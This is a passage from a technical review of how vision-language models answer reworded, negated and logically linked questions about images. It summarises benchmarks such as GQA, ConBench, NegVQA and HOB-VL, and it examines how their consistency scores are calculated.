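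The same paper reports a much worse result for questions about size, on images that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. The original question was "Which is bigger?" and one of the variants was "Which is smaller?" Agreement between the two was 48% to 54%. These questions mean opposite things and should get opposite answers, so the result doesn't show a failure to recognize a rewording.

A model that understood both questions would name a different object each time. Agreement would then be close to 0% if one compares the objects named, or close to 100% if one compares whether the answers were correct. A result near 50% is what unrelated answers would produce. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take it as a sign that the models match keywords instead of comparing sizes. But a model that ignored the word "smaller" would name the same object both times, which would also put agreement at one of the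 extremes, so the models' behavior seems less regular than that.

### Changing the instructions or the options

*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) keeps multiple-choice questions the same and changes the instructions around them. Its three sets of instructions contain the same information, but one asks the model to imagine being a student for whom correct answers are crucial. On questions about the order of objects, Gemini Flash averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across the three sets. The open model Idefics2 averaged 59.1%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

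They also gave each question three different sets of answer options and counted it as correct only if the model got all three right. For counting questions, the correct number was the same in every set, though one set might give it as "3" and another as "there are 3". The largest drop on these questions was 33.6 points, for LLaVA 1.6, from 45.2% with one set of options to 11.6% with all three.

As with the groups of four in *NaturalBench*, some of this drop occurs because the model has to be right several times to score. If success on one set of options were unrelated to success on the others, LLaVA would have scored about 9%, not much lower than its actual 11.6%. Gemini fell from 57.2% to 36.4%, well above the 19% expected if its successes were unrelated. The wrong options changed too, so these figures measure more than sensitivity to wording.

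### Did the rewordings keep the meaning?

A changed answer counts against a model only if the rewording means the same as the original question. Language models that write rewordings don't always preserve the meaning. In an example from *MM-R³*, the original question asks for the name of the purple vegetable on a pizza, and the answer is "onion". One rewording asks for the name of a round, white vegetable commonly used in cooking. Another asks for a vegetable that is often sautéed or grilled, which could just as well be a pepper. A third asks for a vegetable with layers that makes people cry, which can be answered without the image. The prompt encouraged these changes in meaning because it gave GPT-3.5 the answer and asked for different types of questions that would lead to it.

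The studies differ in how they guarded against such cases:

| Study | Source of the wordings | Check on their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | people | people reviewed all 121,512 and rejected 1.1%, which were then rewritten |
| Chou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | people judged 93% of a sample of 300 equivalent; the model InternVL-26B judged 88% of the full set equivalent |
| Quan and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | people checked them by hand |
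| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | none reported |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | a fixed list of eight | the list is short enough for readers to check |

MUTAN's accuracy fell by 12 points on the reworded questions in VQA-Rephrasings, and faulty rewordings can't explain much of that drop. Reviewers rejected only about 1% of the rewordings, so they would have had to miss many bad ones for faulty wording to be the main cause.

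In *MM-R³*, the share of inconsistency that faulty rewordings and random sampling could explain depends on the model. Each consistency score compares two rewordings, so if 7% of rewordings are faulty, as the human check suggests, at most 14% of pairs contain a faulty one. At the 12% rate implied by InternVL-26B's judgments, the limit is 24%. GPT-4o's answers disagreed on 39% of pairs, and about 15% of its answers disagreed even when the question was identical. In the worst case, faulty rewordings and random sampling together could account for 29 to 39 of those 39 percentage points.

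LLaVA-1.5 answered without random sampling, and its answers still disagreed on 52% of pairs. Faulty rewordings could explain at most 24 points of that, leaving at least 27. They probably explain less, because the 24-point figure assumes that every faulty rewording changes the model's answer, and GPT-3.5 wrote all three rewordings to have the same answer. Some of the remaining disagreements may be pairs of answers that mean the same thing but fall below the similarity threshold.

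The 67% stability figure from Rosenfeld and colleagues is more exposed to this problem, because a single faulty rewording out of ten can make a question look unstable. If 4% of the rewordings had a different correct answer, and these were spread at random, about a third of the questions would have at least one, and even a model that never made a mistake would score about 67%.

However, much of the instability appears to be real. Accuracy on the original wording was 85% for the stable questions and about 66% for the others. If the instability came only from faulty rewordings, the two figures should be about the same, because faulty rewordings would affect questions regardless of whether the model had answered the original correctly.

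This allows a rough estimate of how many questions only look unstable because of a faulty rewording. Suppose the model gets 85% of those right but does no better than guessing, at 50%, on questions where its answer is truly unstable. If its accuracy on the whole mix is 66%, about 45% of the questions only look unstable. The share is smaller if the model does better than guessing on the truly unstable questions. The estimate also assumes that faulty rewordings are spread evenly. They may be more common for complicated questions, which the model is also more likely to get wrong, and the estimate would then be too low.

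The butterfly question mentioned earlier is a clear case of real instability, because "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" have the same correct answer.

The best estimates of the effect come from rewordings that people have checked or can easily check. In the color experiment, each rewording changed the result about 6% of the time for the three smaller models and 20% of the time for InternVL2-26B. On the science questions, the rates were 8% and 13%. In *CARETS*, people's majority answers also differed on 3.4% of reworded pairs.

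### Results from late 2026

Newer studies still find that rewording changes answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that it changed 8% to 23% of answers about pathology slides, and *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that it changed 3% to 38% of answers about breast density. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) describes consistency under rewording as moderate for driving scenes, with some rewordings reversing a model's decision.

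Rewording no longer seems to reduce accuracy much, though. It lowered MUTAN's score by 12 points in 2019, but the pathology study found no detectable change in accuracy for any of its four systems. In the mammography study, the largest drop was 5.4 points, and most changes were from one wrong answer to another. A tester who compared only accuracy before and after rewording would therefore miss most of the changed answers.

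The models named in these results include Qwen3-VL, MedGemma and LLaVA-OneVision, which are all open. The leading proprietary models may be more consistent, since the more accurate models in *MM-R³* also tended to be more consistent.

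## Questions whose answers must fit together

Two questions can mean different things and still restrict each other's answers. For example, "there are two red buses" and "all the buses are blue" can't both be true of the same photograph. To look for such contradictions, a tester can turn each question and its answer into a statement, as described earlier, and work out how the statements relate.

The photograph of two red buses and one blue one gives an example of each relation, with "two" meaning exactly two:

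| Relation | Statement A | Statement B | Combination ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | "How many red buses are there?" "Two" | "Are there two red buses?" "Yes" | accepting one and rejecting the other |
| One-way entailment | "How many red buses are there?" "Two" | "Is there a red bus?" "Yes" | accepting A and rejecting B |
| Exclusion | "How many red buses are there?" "Two" | "Are all the buses blue?" "Yes" | accepting both |
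| No relation | "Are there two red buses?" "Yes" | "Is there a blue bus?" "Yes" | none |

One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Exclusion is a form of entailment, since "there are two red buses" entails "not all the buses are blue". A method that handles entailment can therefore handle all four cases.

Some relations between statements depend on background knowledge. Tascon-Morales and colleagues treat "this is a vegetarian pizza" and "the pizza has no meat on it" as equivalent, but for anyone who doesn't count fish as meat, an anchovy pizza can have no meat on it and still not be vegetarian.

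### Early tests

Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, built a dataset called ConVQA from sets of questions about the same visual fact. They generated one part automatically from existing human annotations of the objects, attributes and relations in photographs. A white cup, for example, led to "Is the cup white?", "Is the cup black?" and "What color is cup?" This part has about 880,000 questions in 256,000 sets, and workers cleaned a smaller test set of 12,325 questions. For the other part, workers wrote questions linked by common sense, about 3.5 per image for 6,439 images. Some of these links are loose, as in the set that pairs "Is the bun processed?" with "Is that hot dog bun healthy?"

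Their main score, perfect consistency, is the share of sets in which every answer is right. A strong system of the time answered 70.3% of the cleaned automatic questions correctly but got only 36.3% of the sets entirely right. On the commonsense questions, the figures were 60.0% and 26.1%. Further training on both kinds of question raised the score for automatic sets to 54.7%, but the commonsense score fell slightly to 24.7%, so the system had probably learned the templates more than the underlying logic. Like the consensus score, perfect consistency gives no credit for wrong answers that fit together.

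*GQA* (2019) introduced a different score for a dataset of 22.7 million automatically generated questions. Each question has a structured representation of its meaning, from which software can derive the questions it entails. If the apple is red, for example, the answer to "Is the apple green?" must be "no". Let $Q$ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly and $E_q$ the set of questions whose answers follow from question $q$ and its correct answer. The consistency score is

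$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\text{number of questions in } E_q \text{ answered correctly}}{|E_q|}.$$

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Network given only the image | 17.8% | 62.4% |
| Network given only the question | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| MAC, the best system tested | 54.1% | 81.6% |
| People | 89.3% | 98.4% |

The first two rows show how high the score can be without any visual reasoning. A network that receives only the image has to give the same answer to every question about it, yet it scored 62.4%. If "yes" happens to be the right answer to one question, it is probably right for many of the entailed questions too.

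In *CARETS*, Jimenez and colleagues used more than 190,000 pairs, each testing a single ability, instead of large sets of entailed questions. Besides the rewording, negation and image tests described earlier, they swapped the order of options, made a word broader or narrower, and replaced an adjective with its opposite. LXMERT gave matching answers to 71.0% of pairs such as "a van or a truck" and "a truck or a van", while people did so for 98.8%. When an adjective was replaced with its opposite, LXMERT changed its answer in 71.1% of pairs and people changed theirs in 89.0%.

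The test of broader and narrower words uses entailment in two directions. If a photograph shows a steak, it shows meat, and if it shows no meat, it shows no steak. The MMBT model kept its answer in 80% of pairs where the right answer was "no", but in only 61% of pairs where it was "yes". A tendency to answer "no" could produce this gap even if the model handled both directions equally well.

### Training on implications

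Le Ngo, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Logically Consistent Loss for Visual Question Answering*, used the relations in *GQA* for training. They grouped questions about the same object, such as what color a pipe is, whether it looks silver and whether it is black, and penalized a system when its answers didn't fit the known relations. Questions written by people don't usually come with such relations, so Tascon-Morales and colleagues trained a language model to predict them. They used Introspect, a dataset that pairs questions requiring reasoning with simpler questions about what is visible. Their method has four steps:

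1. Turn each yes/no question and its annotated answer into a sentence. For "Is it winter?" with the answer "yes", a simple rule swaps the first two words to give "It is winter."
2. Train BERT, an early language model, on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
3. Train it further on 2,000 pairs from Introspect with hand-labelled relations.
4. Run the model on each remaining pair in both orders. Entailment in one order gives a one-way relation, entailment in both gives equivalence, and a neutral result in both means that the statements are unrelated.

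The final model predicted 78.7% of relations correctly. Negations and unusual descriptions, such as a cat typing a text message, caused some of its errors. Of the 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, 60% had a one-way relation in one direction, 11% had one in the other direction, 17% were equivalent and 12% were unrelated. A method that assumed the same direction for every pair, as some earlier work did, would be wrong for at least 23% of them.

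For a statement A that entails B, let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the system gives to A and $\pi_2$ the probability it gives to B. The training penalty, or loss, is

$$L = -(1-\pi_2)\log(1-\pi_1) - \pi_1 \log \pi_2.$$

The loss is large when the system confidently violates the entailment by accepting A and rejecting B. Suppose A is "there are two red buses", B is "there is a red bus", and the system gives each of its answers a probability of 90%:

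| "Are there two red buses?" | "Is there a red bus?" | Violation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.33 |
| yes | no | yes | 4.14 |
| no | yes | no | 0.02 |
| no | no | no | 0.33 |

The new loss is the same for two "no" answers, which are both wrong for this photograph, as for two "yes" answers. Tascon-Morales and colleagues therefore added it, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. If the weight is too high, consistency keeps rising but accuracy falls.

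With a suitable weight, LXMERT's consistency on Introspect rose from 76.2% to 78.8%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.2%. A medical system that answered questions about photographs of the retina gained more, with consistency rising from 90.0% to 95.8% and accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%. The retina dataset came with known relations, which may have helped.

A cruder fix that required no retraining was to reverse LXMERT's answer to the second question in every pair flagged as inconsistent. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, so this fix could reverse correct answers. It raised consistency to 87.6% but cut accuracy to 65.8%.

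### One fact in several formats

A tester can also ask about the same fact in different formats. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConBench, a benchmark with 1,000 images. Each image has a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and a short-answer question about the same fact, and the model must also write a caption. In one example, LLaVA-7B described a man wearing a dinosaur costume, but when asked whether a human was playing the dinosaur, it answered "No, they are dinosaurs".

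The main score is the share of images for which the model gets all three questions right. Qwen-VL-Max had the highest score of the 14 models, at 37.0%, followed by GPT-4o at 35.7% and InternVL-v1.2P-40B at 34.7%. LLaVA-v1.5-7B had the lowest, at 16.6%.

Much of this apparent inconsistency arises because some question formats are harder than others. On questions about directly visible things, GPT-4o answered 89.2% of the yes/no questions, 79.4% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.4% of the open questions correctly. It got all three right for 55.0% of images. That figure couldn't have exceeded 64.4%, its score on the open questions, and would have been about 46% if success in one format were unrelated to success in the others. Open answers also had to be spelled much like the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong.

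Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the captions with the three answers. On average, GPT-4o's answers agreed with its captions in 62.2% of cases and LLaVA-v1.5-7B's in 38.4%. Not all of the remaining cases are contradictions, because GPT-4 had to reply "yes" or "no" when asked if the answer was correct according to the caption, even if the caption didn't mention the fact.

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, avoided this problem by starting with claims that the captions did make. They turned each claim into a yes/no question and asked the same model. One model's caption described a potted plant and a dining table in a living room that had neither. When asked about each object separately, the model said it wasn't there.

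Han and colleagues checked 100 short answers by hand for each of two open models to see whether the short answers or the captions were more trustworthy. When LLaVA-v1.5-7B said "no", it was right 94% of the time about whether an object was present, 80% about attributes and 77% about relations between objects. Its "yes" answers were about as reliable. Each percentage covers only part of the 100 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that when a caption and a short answer conflict, the caption is usually wrong. Han and colleagues used these conflicts as a training signal to reduce false details in captions.

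Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, seem to have found the opposite. They took open-ended questions that a model had answered correctly and asked about the same facts in yes/no and multiple-choice form. On questions from *GQA*, models from three open families (Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V) answered incorrectly in at least one of the new formats more than 15% of the time. Spatial relations and counting were among the tasks most affected.

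These results are compatible with those from ConBench. Fan and colleagues selected facts that the model got right in the open format, so its accuracy on them could only fall. Starting with correct yes/no answers and then asking open questions would also show losses, probably larger ones, because open accuracy was much lower in ConBench. The 15% figure also counts an answer as lost if it was lost in either format. If each format lost 8% of the answers independently, the combined rate would be just over 15%.

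### When the first answer is wrong

The consistency score in *GQA* and the measure used by Fan and colleagues both leave out cases where the first answer is wrong, so they can't distinguish a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other from one that contradicts itself whenever it makes a mistake.

Suppose we show two models 100 photographs, each with one red apple, and ask them "What color is the apple?" and then "Is the apple red?"

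| Answers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| "red", then "yes" | 54 | 54 |
| "red", then "no" | 6 | 6 |
| "green", then "no" | 36 | 4 |
| "green", then "yes" | 4 | 36 |
| **Consistency when the first answer is right** | 90% | 90% |
| **Photographs with a contradiction** | 10% | 42% |
| **Accuracy over both questions** | 59% | 75% |

The two models get the same consistency score, but Model Y contradicts itself four times as often. Model Y is also more accurate, because the second answers that contradict its first ones are correct. A model like X might be misreading the color and then reasoning correctly from that mistake, which is a different problem from Y's and might need a different fix.

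The scores of Tascon-Morales and colleagues have a similar gap, even though their definition covers two wrong answers that contradict each other. In their experiments, they built each statement from a question and its annotated answer, so the model is right when it accepts a statement and wrong when it rejects one. The count therefore includes only pairs where the model is right about A and wrong about B.

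This gap would matter little if models rarely made errors that fit together. Zhang and colleagues report that such errors are rare in ConBench, where a model gave the same wrong answer to the multiple-choice and open questions in at most 0.5% of cases. But that figure is probably low partly because the formats differ. An open answer can be anything, and it matches only if it repeats one of the three wrong multiple-choice options. When the format stays the same, repeated errors are common. As described earlier, nearly half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on *NaturalBench* stayed the same across ten rewordings.

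### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer tests include cases where both answers are wrong and report them separately from cases where both are right. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in ConVBench, which has two linked questions per image. A pair counts as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong.

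| | Consistent | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 71.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 70.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1% | 4.4% | 57.7% |

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny seems more consistent than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but in almost all of its consistent pairs both answers are wrong, and they may not even fit together. A pair counts as consistent whenever both answers are wrong, even if the model answers "five" to one question about the number of buses and "one" to another.

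The opposite mistake is also possible, because some pairs in ConVBench are not equivalent. One example asks whether a batter has hit the ball and whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. A ball that was hit flies away, but a missed ball can too, so a model that says the batter hasn't hit the ball and that the ball is flying away has not contradicted itself. If the batter did hit the ball, though, the first answer is wrong and the second is right, and the pair counts as inconsistent.

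*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) compares text-only and image versions of questions about everyday culture, and its agreement score has the same limitation. GPT-4o was right on 63.4% of the text-only questions, 92.0% of the image questions and 60.8% of both, which leaves 5.5% where it got both wrong. Adding 60.8% and 5.5% gives the reported agreement of 66.3%. The score must therefore count any two wrong answers as agreement, even if the model chose different options.

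*Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* compares a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with its answers to later yes/no questions, one for each option. Since only one option can be right, a consistent model should accept the option it chose and reject the rest.

For option $k$, let $m_k$ be the probability of choosing it in the multiple-choice question and $y_k$ the probability of accepting it on its own. The score is

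$$\max_k \sqrt{m_k \sqrt{y_k \cdot \min_{i \neq k}(1 - y_i)}}\,.$$

If a model chooses "two" red buses with a probability of 0.9, accepts "two" on its own with the same probability, and accepts each of the other options with a probability of 0.1, its score is 0.9. If it instead accepts "three" with a probability of 0.6, its score falls to 0.73. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that wrongly chose "three" and rejected "two" with the same confidence would also score 0.9.

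The paper also used the correct answers to check how often models accepted only the right option. On ConBench, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but passed this stricter test on only 21.4%. Gemma 3 12B answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly (70.8%) but passed the stricter test more than twice as often (46.2%). Part of the drop is again arithmetic, because a model that judged each of four options correctly 68% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 21% of the time.

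## Negation and logically equivalent questions

Some questions use the words "and", "or" and "not" to combine claims about an image. Logicians call such combinations Boolean and give the three words exact meanings. Suppose an image shows a red circle labelled A and a blue triangle labelled B. Then "A is red" is true, and "B is a square" is false.

- AND is true only if both parts are true, so "A is red and B is a square" is false.
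- OR is true if at least one part is true, so "A is red or B is a square" is true. It is also true when both parts are.
- NOT reverses a statement, so "B is not a square" is true.

The 19th-century logician Augustus De Morgan gave his name to two laws for moving a NOT into or out of a combination:

$$\neg(P \wedge Q) \equiv \neg P \vee \neg Q, \qquad \neg(P \vee Q) \equiv \neg P \wedge \neg Q.$$

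Here $\neg$ stands for NOT, $\wedge$ for AND, $\vee$ for OR, and $\equiv$ means that the two sides are always true or false together. By these laws, "A is red and B is not a square" is equivalent to "It is false that A is not red or B is a square". The table checks all four possible pictures:

| A is red | B is a square | "A is red and B is not a square" | "A is not red or B is a square" | NOT applied to the previous column |
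|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | false |
| true | false | **true** | false | **true** |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | false |

Because the equivalence holds for every picture, nobody has to judge whether the new version kept the meaning. The English wording can be ambiguous, though, because a reader might apply "It is false that" only to "A is not red". For a picture in which A is red and B is a square, that reading changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

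A model can get such a question wrong for three reasons. It may misperceive the image, for example by taking the triangle for a square. It may misread the question by skipping a "not" or applying it to the wrong part. Or it may get both the facts and the question's structure right but combine them incorrectly.

### The first test of combined questions

Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *VQA-LOL*, ran the first test of Boolean combinations of visual questions. They took yes/no questions from VQA v2 whose answers all annotators agreed on, and combined pairs about the same photograph. In one photograph, a man stands at an open fridge. The answer to "Is there beer?" is "yes" and the answer to "Is the man wearing shoes?" is "no", so the answer to "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" must be "yes". Each pair produced ten new questions, for a total of 1.25 million.

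LXMERT answered 86.7% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly but only 50.8% of the combined ones, which is close to chance. Gokhale and colleagues then split each combined question into its parts, had LXMERT answer them separately, and combined the answers with ordinary logic. This raised accuracy to 86.4%, so LXMERT could detect most of the relevant facts. Its errors came from interpreting the combined question or working out the answer.

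Combining two uncertain answers doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because a mistake about one part often doesn't change the result. If the model correctly judges one part of an AND question false, for example, a mistake about the other part makes no difference. With 87% accuracy on each part, independent errors and all combinations of true and false equally common, combining the answers with perfect logic would get about 88% of AND and OR questions right. On a companion dataset with parts based on object labels and captions, the splitting procedure scored 74.3%, so LXMERT got more of those parts wrong.

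Training LXMERT on combined questions raised its accuracy on them to 85.0%. A version trained on questions with at most one logical operation scored 84.0% on new questions of that kind but 62.0% on questions with several operations. This version had apparently learned particular forms of question more than the logic behind them.

Gokhale and colleagues also tried a training penalty based on the laws of probability. If a model gives the two parts probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being true, the probability that both are true must satisfy

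$$\max(0,\, p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; p(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2).$$

The penalty pushes the model's combined answer towards "yes" if the midpoint of this range is above one half, and towards "no" otherwise. With one mixture of training data, it raised LXMERT's accuracy on combined questions from 70.3% to 75.3%. However, the rule is flawed because it can push towards "no" even when the model would answer "yes" to each part. For example, if each part has a 0.6 probability of "yes", the range runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and its midpoint is 0.4.

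People don't always follow strict logic either. Gokhale and colleagues note that someone asked "Did you eat the pizza and did you like it?" might reply "Yes, but I did not like it", although the logical answer is "no". Similarly, "no" in reply to "Is the man not wearing shoes?" can mean that he isn't wearing any. This may be why people in *CARETS* gave opposite answers to a question and its negation only about 89% of the time.

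### Skipping the "not"

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided the ambiguity of "yes" and "no" by using questions with two named options. They had GPT-4o negate multiple-choice questions from 20 existing datasets, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" They kept the right answer and one wrong answer as options and swapped which one counted as correct. Of 9,018 questions, 7,379 could be negated, and 97 of the 100 checked by hand were negated correctly.

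The negated questions use the same images and options as the originals, so a model that can answer the original only has to notice the "not" and choose the other option. The 20 models scored 29.7 points lower on average on the negated questions. In a human test of 100 negated questions, people scored 89%. Of their 11 errors, 9 were on questions that needed specialist knowledge and 2 were on questions that GPT-4o had converted badly, so the negation itself seems not to have caused them trouble.

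Several models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often answered as if the "not" weren't there. One can estimate how often this happened. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on the original questions, ignores the "not" on a share $g$ of the negated ones, and otherwise answers as well as before. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then

$$N = (1-g)\,a + g\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{a - N}{2a - 1}.$$

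| | Original | Negated | Estimated share with "not" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 70% |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 42% |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 17% |

The estimate is rough, and it fails for one weak model, InstructBLIP-7B, which scored 28.9% on the negated questions, less than it would have scored by ignoring every "not". The two largest models in the table did much better than the small ones. Zhang and colleagues name Qwen2-VL-72B as the best model, but in their results Molmo-72B scored higher on the negated questions.

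In some families, accuracy on negated questions fell as models grew and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at answering the original question, which lowers its accuracy on the negated one as long as it ignores the "not". That can't explain much of the drop from Cambrian-8B to Cambrian-13B, because their accuracy on the original questions was almost the same. Cambrian-13B seems to have ignored the "not" more often. The same is true of the two LLaVA models.

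Newer small models do better. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark with no special instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.6% and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B 73.2%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter models above, while Qwen3-VL-2B scored 51.0%. A prompting method raised the scores of both 8-billion-parameter models to about 76%.

Cai and colleagues also had a language model write 1,000 questions that express negation without the words "not", "no" or "without". Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.5% on these and GPT-4o 56.6%. These results show that the problem isn't limited to a few common words. The scores are lower than on *NegVQA*, but that doesn't prove that negation is harder when those words are absent, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

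### Choosing "No X" when X is visible

The negation can also be in the answer options. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tests this with chest X-rays. Each of the 235 questions in its main test asks which finding is present. One option is a visible finding, such as "Consolidation" (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material). Another is its negation, "No consolidation", which contradicts the X-ray, and the third is a different finding.

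| | Accuracy | Chose "No X" |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.5% | 153 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.2% | 153 (65%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.9% | 105 (45%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.6% | 27 (11%) |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 25 (11%) |
| CheXagent-2-3B | 37.9% | 7 (3%) |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5-7B | 74.0% | 0 |

Guessing would lead to "No X" a third of the time, but MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL chose it about twice that often. The result held on a much larger set of 135,754 questions, where MedGemma-4B chose it 63% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 65% of the time. LLaVA-Med never chose it, so the problem depends on the model.

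The "No X" counts are more reliable than the accuracy figures because "No X" is false whether or not the third option is true. Fang and colleagues describe the third option as another "positive" finding, a word they use elsewhere for findings that are present. If the word means the same here, the third option is also true, and a model that chooses it loses credit for a correct answer.

To test whether the negated option caused the errors, Fang and colleagues replaced the options for 210 of the questions with the correct finding and two absent ones. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7% for MedGemma-4B and from 30.0% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Both models still got about half the questions wrong without a negated option, so they also had trouble recognizing the findings. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%, possibly because the pair "X" and "No X" had hinted at which finding mattered.

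MedGemma-4B also chose the false option more often when the negation was worded "No evidence of X" (215 times) than when it was worded "X is not present" (124 times). Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the original count of 153 to 122 for MedGemma-4B and 57 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Fang and colleagues propose a verifier that corrects answers after the model has given them. It replaces "No X" with "X" when four conditions hold:

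1. Exactly one option is a negation.
2. The model chose it.
3. The question clearly asks for a finding that is present, or for one that is absent.
4. Exactly one other option names the same finding without the negation.

The verifier raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6% and removed every "No X" answer, but it doesn't use the X-ray. In this test, the finding that also appears in negated form is always the correct answer, so every replacement is correct. A program that always chose that finding would score 100% without an image. If neither listed finding were present, "No X" could be the only true option, and the verifier would replace it with a false one.

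A test on 30,000 general chest X-ray questions better indicates the verifier's practical value. The verifier changed 51 of MedGemma-4B's answers, correcting 28 and making 1 correct answer wrong, which raised overall accuracy from 80.36% to 80.45%.

Fang and colleagues also asked models which finding is absent, with "Edema" as the correct answer and "No edema" as a contradiction. GPT-4o chose the negated option for 470 of 507 such questions. This is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, because "No edema" is a natural way to report that edema is absent. The order of the options also affected the results, since the number of negated options MedGemma-4B chose fell from 351 to 256 when Fang and colleagues shuffled them.

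### Ten facts in one question

HOB-VL, the benchmark used earlier to illustrate the conflict rate, has much more complicated questions. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 computer-generated scenes, each with ten labelled shapes, and added 46 photographs. Each yes/no question has ten statements, such as "Object A is blue", and a condition that combines them with AND, OR and NOT. The right answer is "yes" for exactly half the questions.

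Each condition is paired with a logically equivalent one, made by applying De Morgan's laws to up to three of its parts. Software checked that the conditions in all 3,000 pairs were equivalent for all 1,024 true-or-false combinations of ten statements. Faulty rewording therefore can't explain conflicting answers, though it could in some of the earlier tests.

Every question comes in two formats. The symbolic format lists the statements as p1 to p10 and then gives a condition with parts such as "(p6 OR (p7 OR p8))". The English format writes out each statement in full every time it occurs, in indented bullet points under lines such as "Both of the following conditions hold". The indentation shows what each "not" applies to, but the questions are long, with a median of about 1,900 words, compared with 371 for the symbolic format.

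A model often doesn't need all ten facts. The certificate size is the smallest number of facts that settles the answer, whatever the other facts are. For "A is red and B is a square", one false part is enough to settle on "no", so the certificate size is 1. Settling on "yes" takes both parts, so the size is 2. In general, let $F$ be the condition and $a$ the list of true and false values for the image. Then

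$$c_F(a) = \min\{\,|T| : F(z) = F(a) \text{ for every } z \text{ that matches } a \text{ on the statements in } T\,\}.$$

One HOB-VL condition requires, among other things, that either D is orange, G is a triangle or J is a circle. In the image, D is yellow, G is a circle and J is a triangle. These three facts make the condition false, so its certificate size, the number of facts needed to settle the answer, is 3. A condition that is true when an odd number of the ten statements are true has a certificate size of 10, because the answer depends on every fact. Sizes in the benchmark range from 3 to 10.

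### Near chance, with very different conflict rates

Wang and colleagues tested eight models in September 2026, including one both with and without thinking mode. The eight configurations with thinking off or at its minimum scored between 48.5% and 50.6% across both formats, no better than chance. Their conflict rates varied much more. The table shows the results for the English format, along with the conflict rate expected from random answers with the same share of "yes".

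| | Accuracy | Said "yes" | Conflict | Conflict if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX | 50.4% | 98.6% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7% | 89.1% | 13.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.5% | 80.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 63.3% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.9% | 51.2% | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 49.6% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.2% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 23.5% |
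| DeepSeek Flash | 49.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

DeepSeek's conflict rate is low for the same reason as GLM's, except that DeepSeek almost always said "no". Llama 4 Scout said "yes" about half the time, yet its answers agreed on 85% of pairs. Something in the questions must have led it to answer both versions the same way, but its accuracy shows that this had little to do with the correct answer. The two versions share most of their text, so the model may have been responding to surface features of the condition.

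### How accuracy and conflict can rise together

As mentioned earlier, thinking mode raised both GLM's accuracy on the symbolic questions, from 48.6% to 63.5%, and its conflict rate, from 18.9% to 36.5%. The numbers of pairs show how both could happen:

| GLM, symbolic format | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
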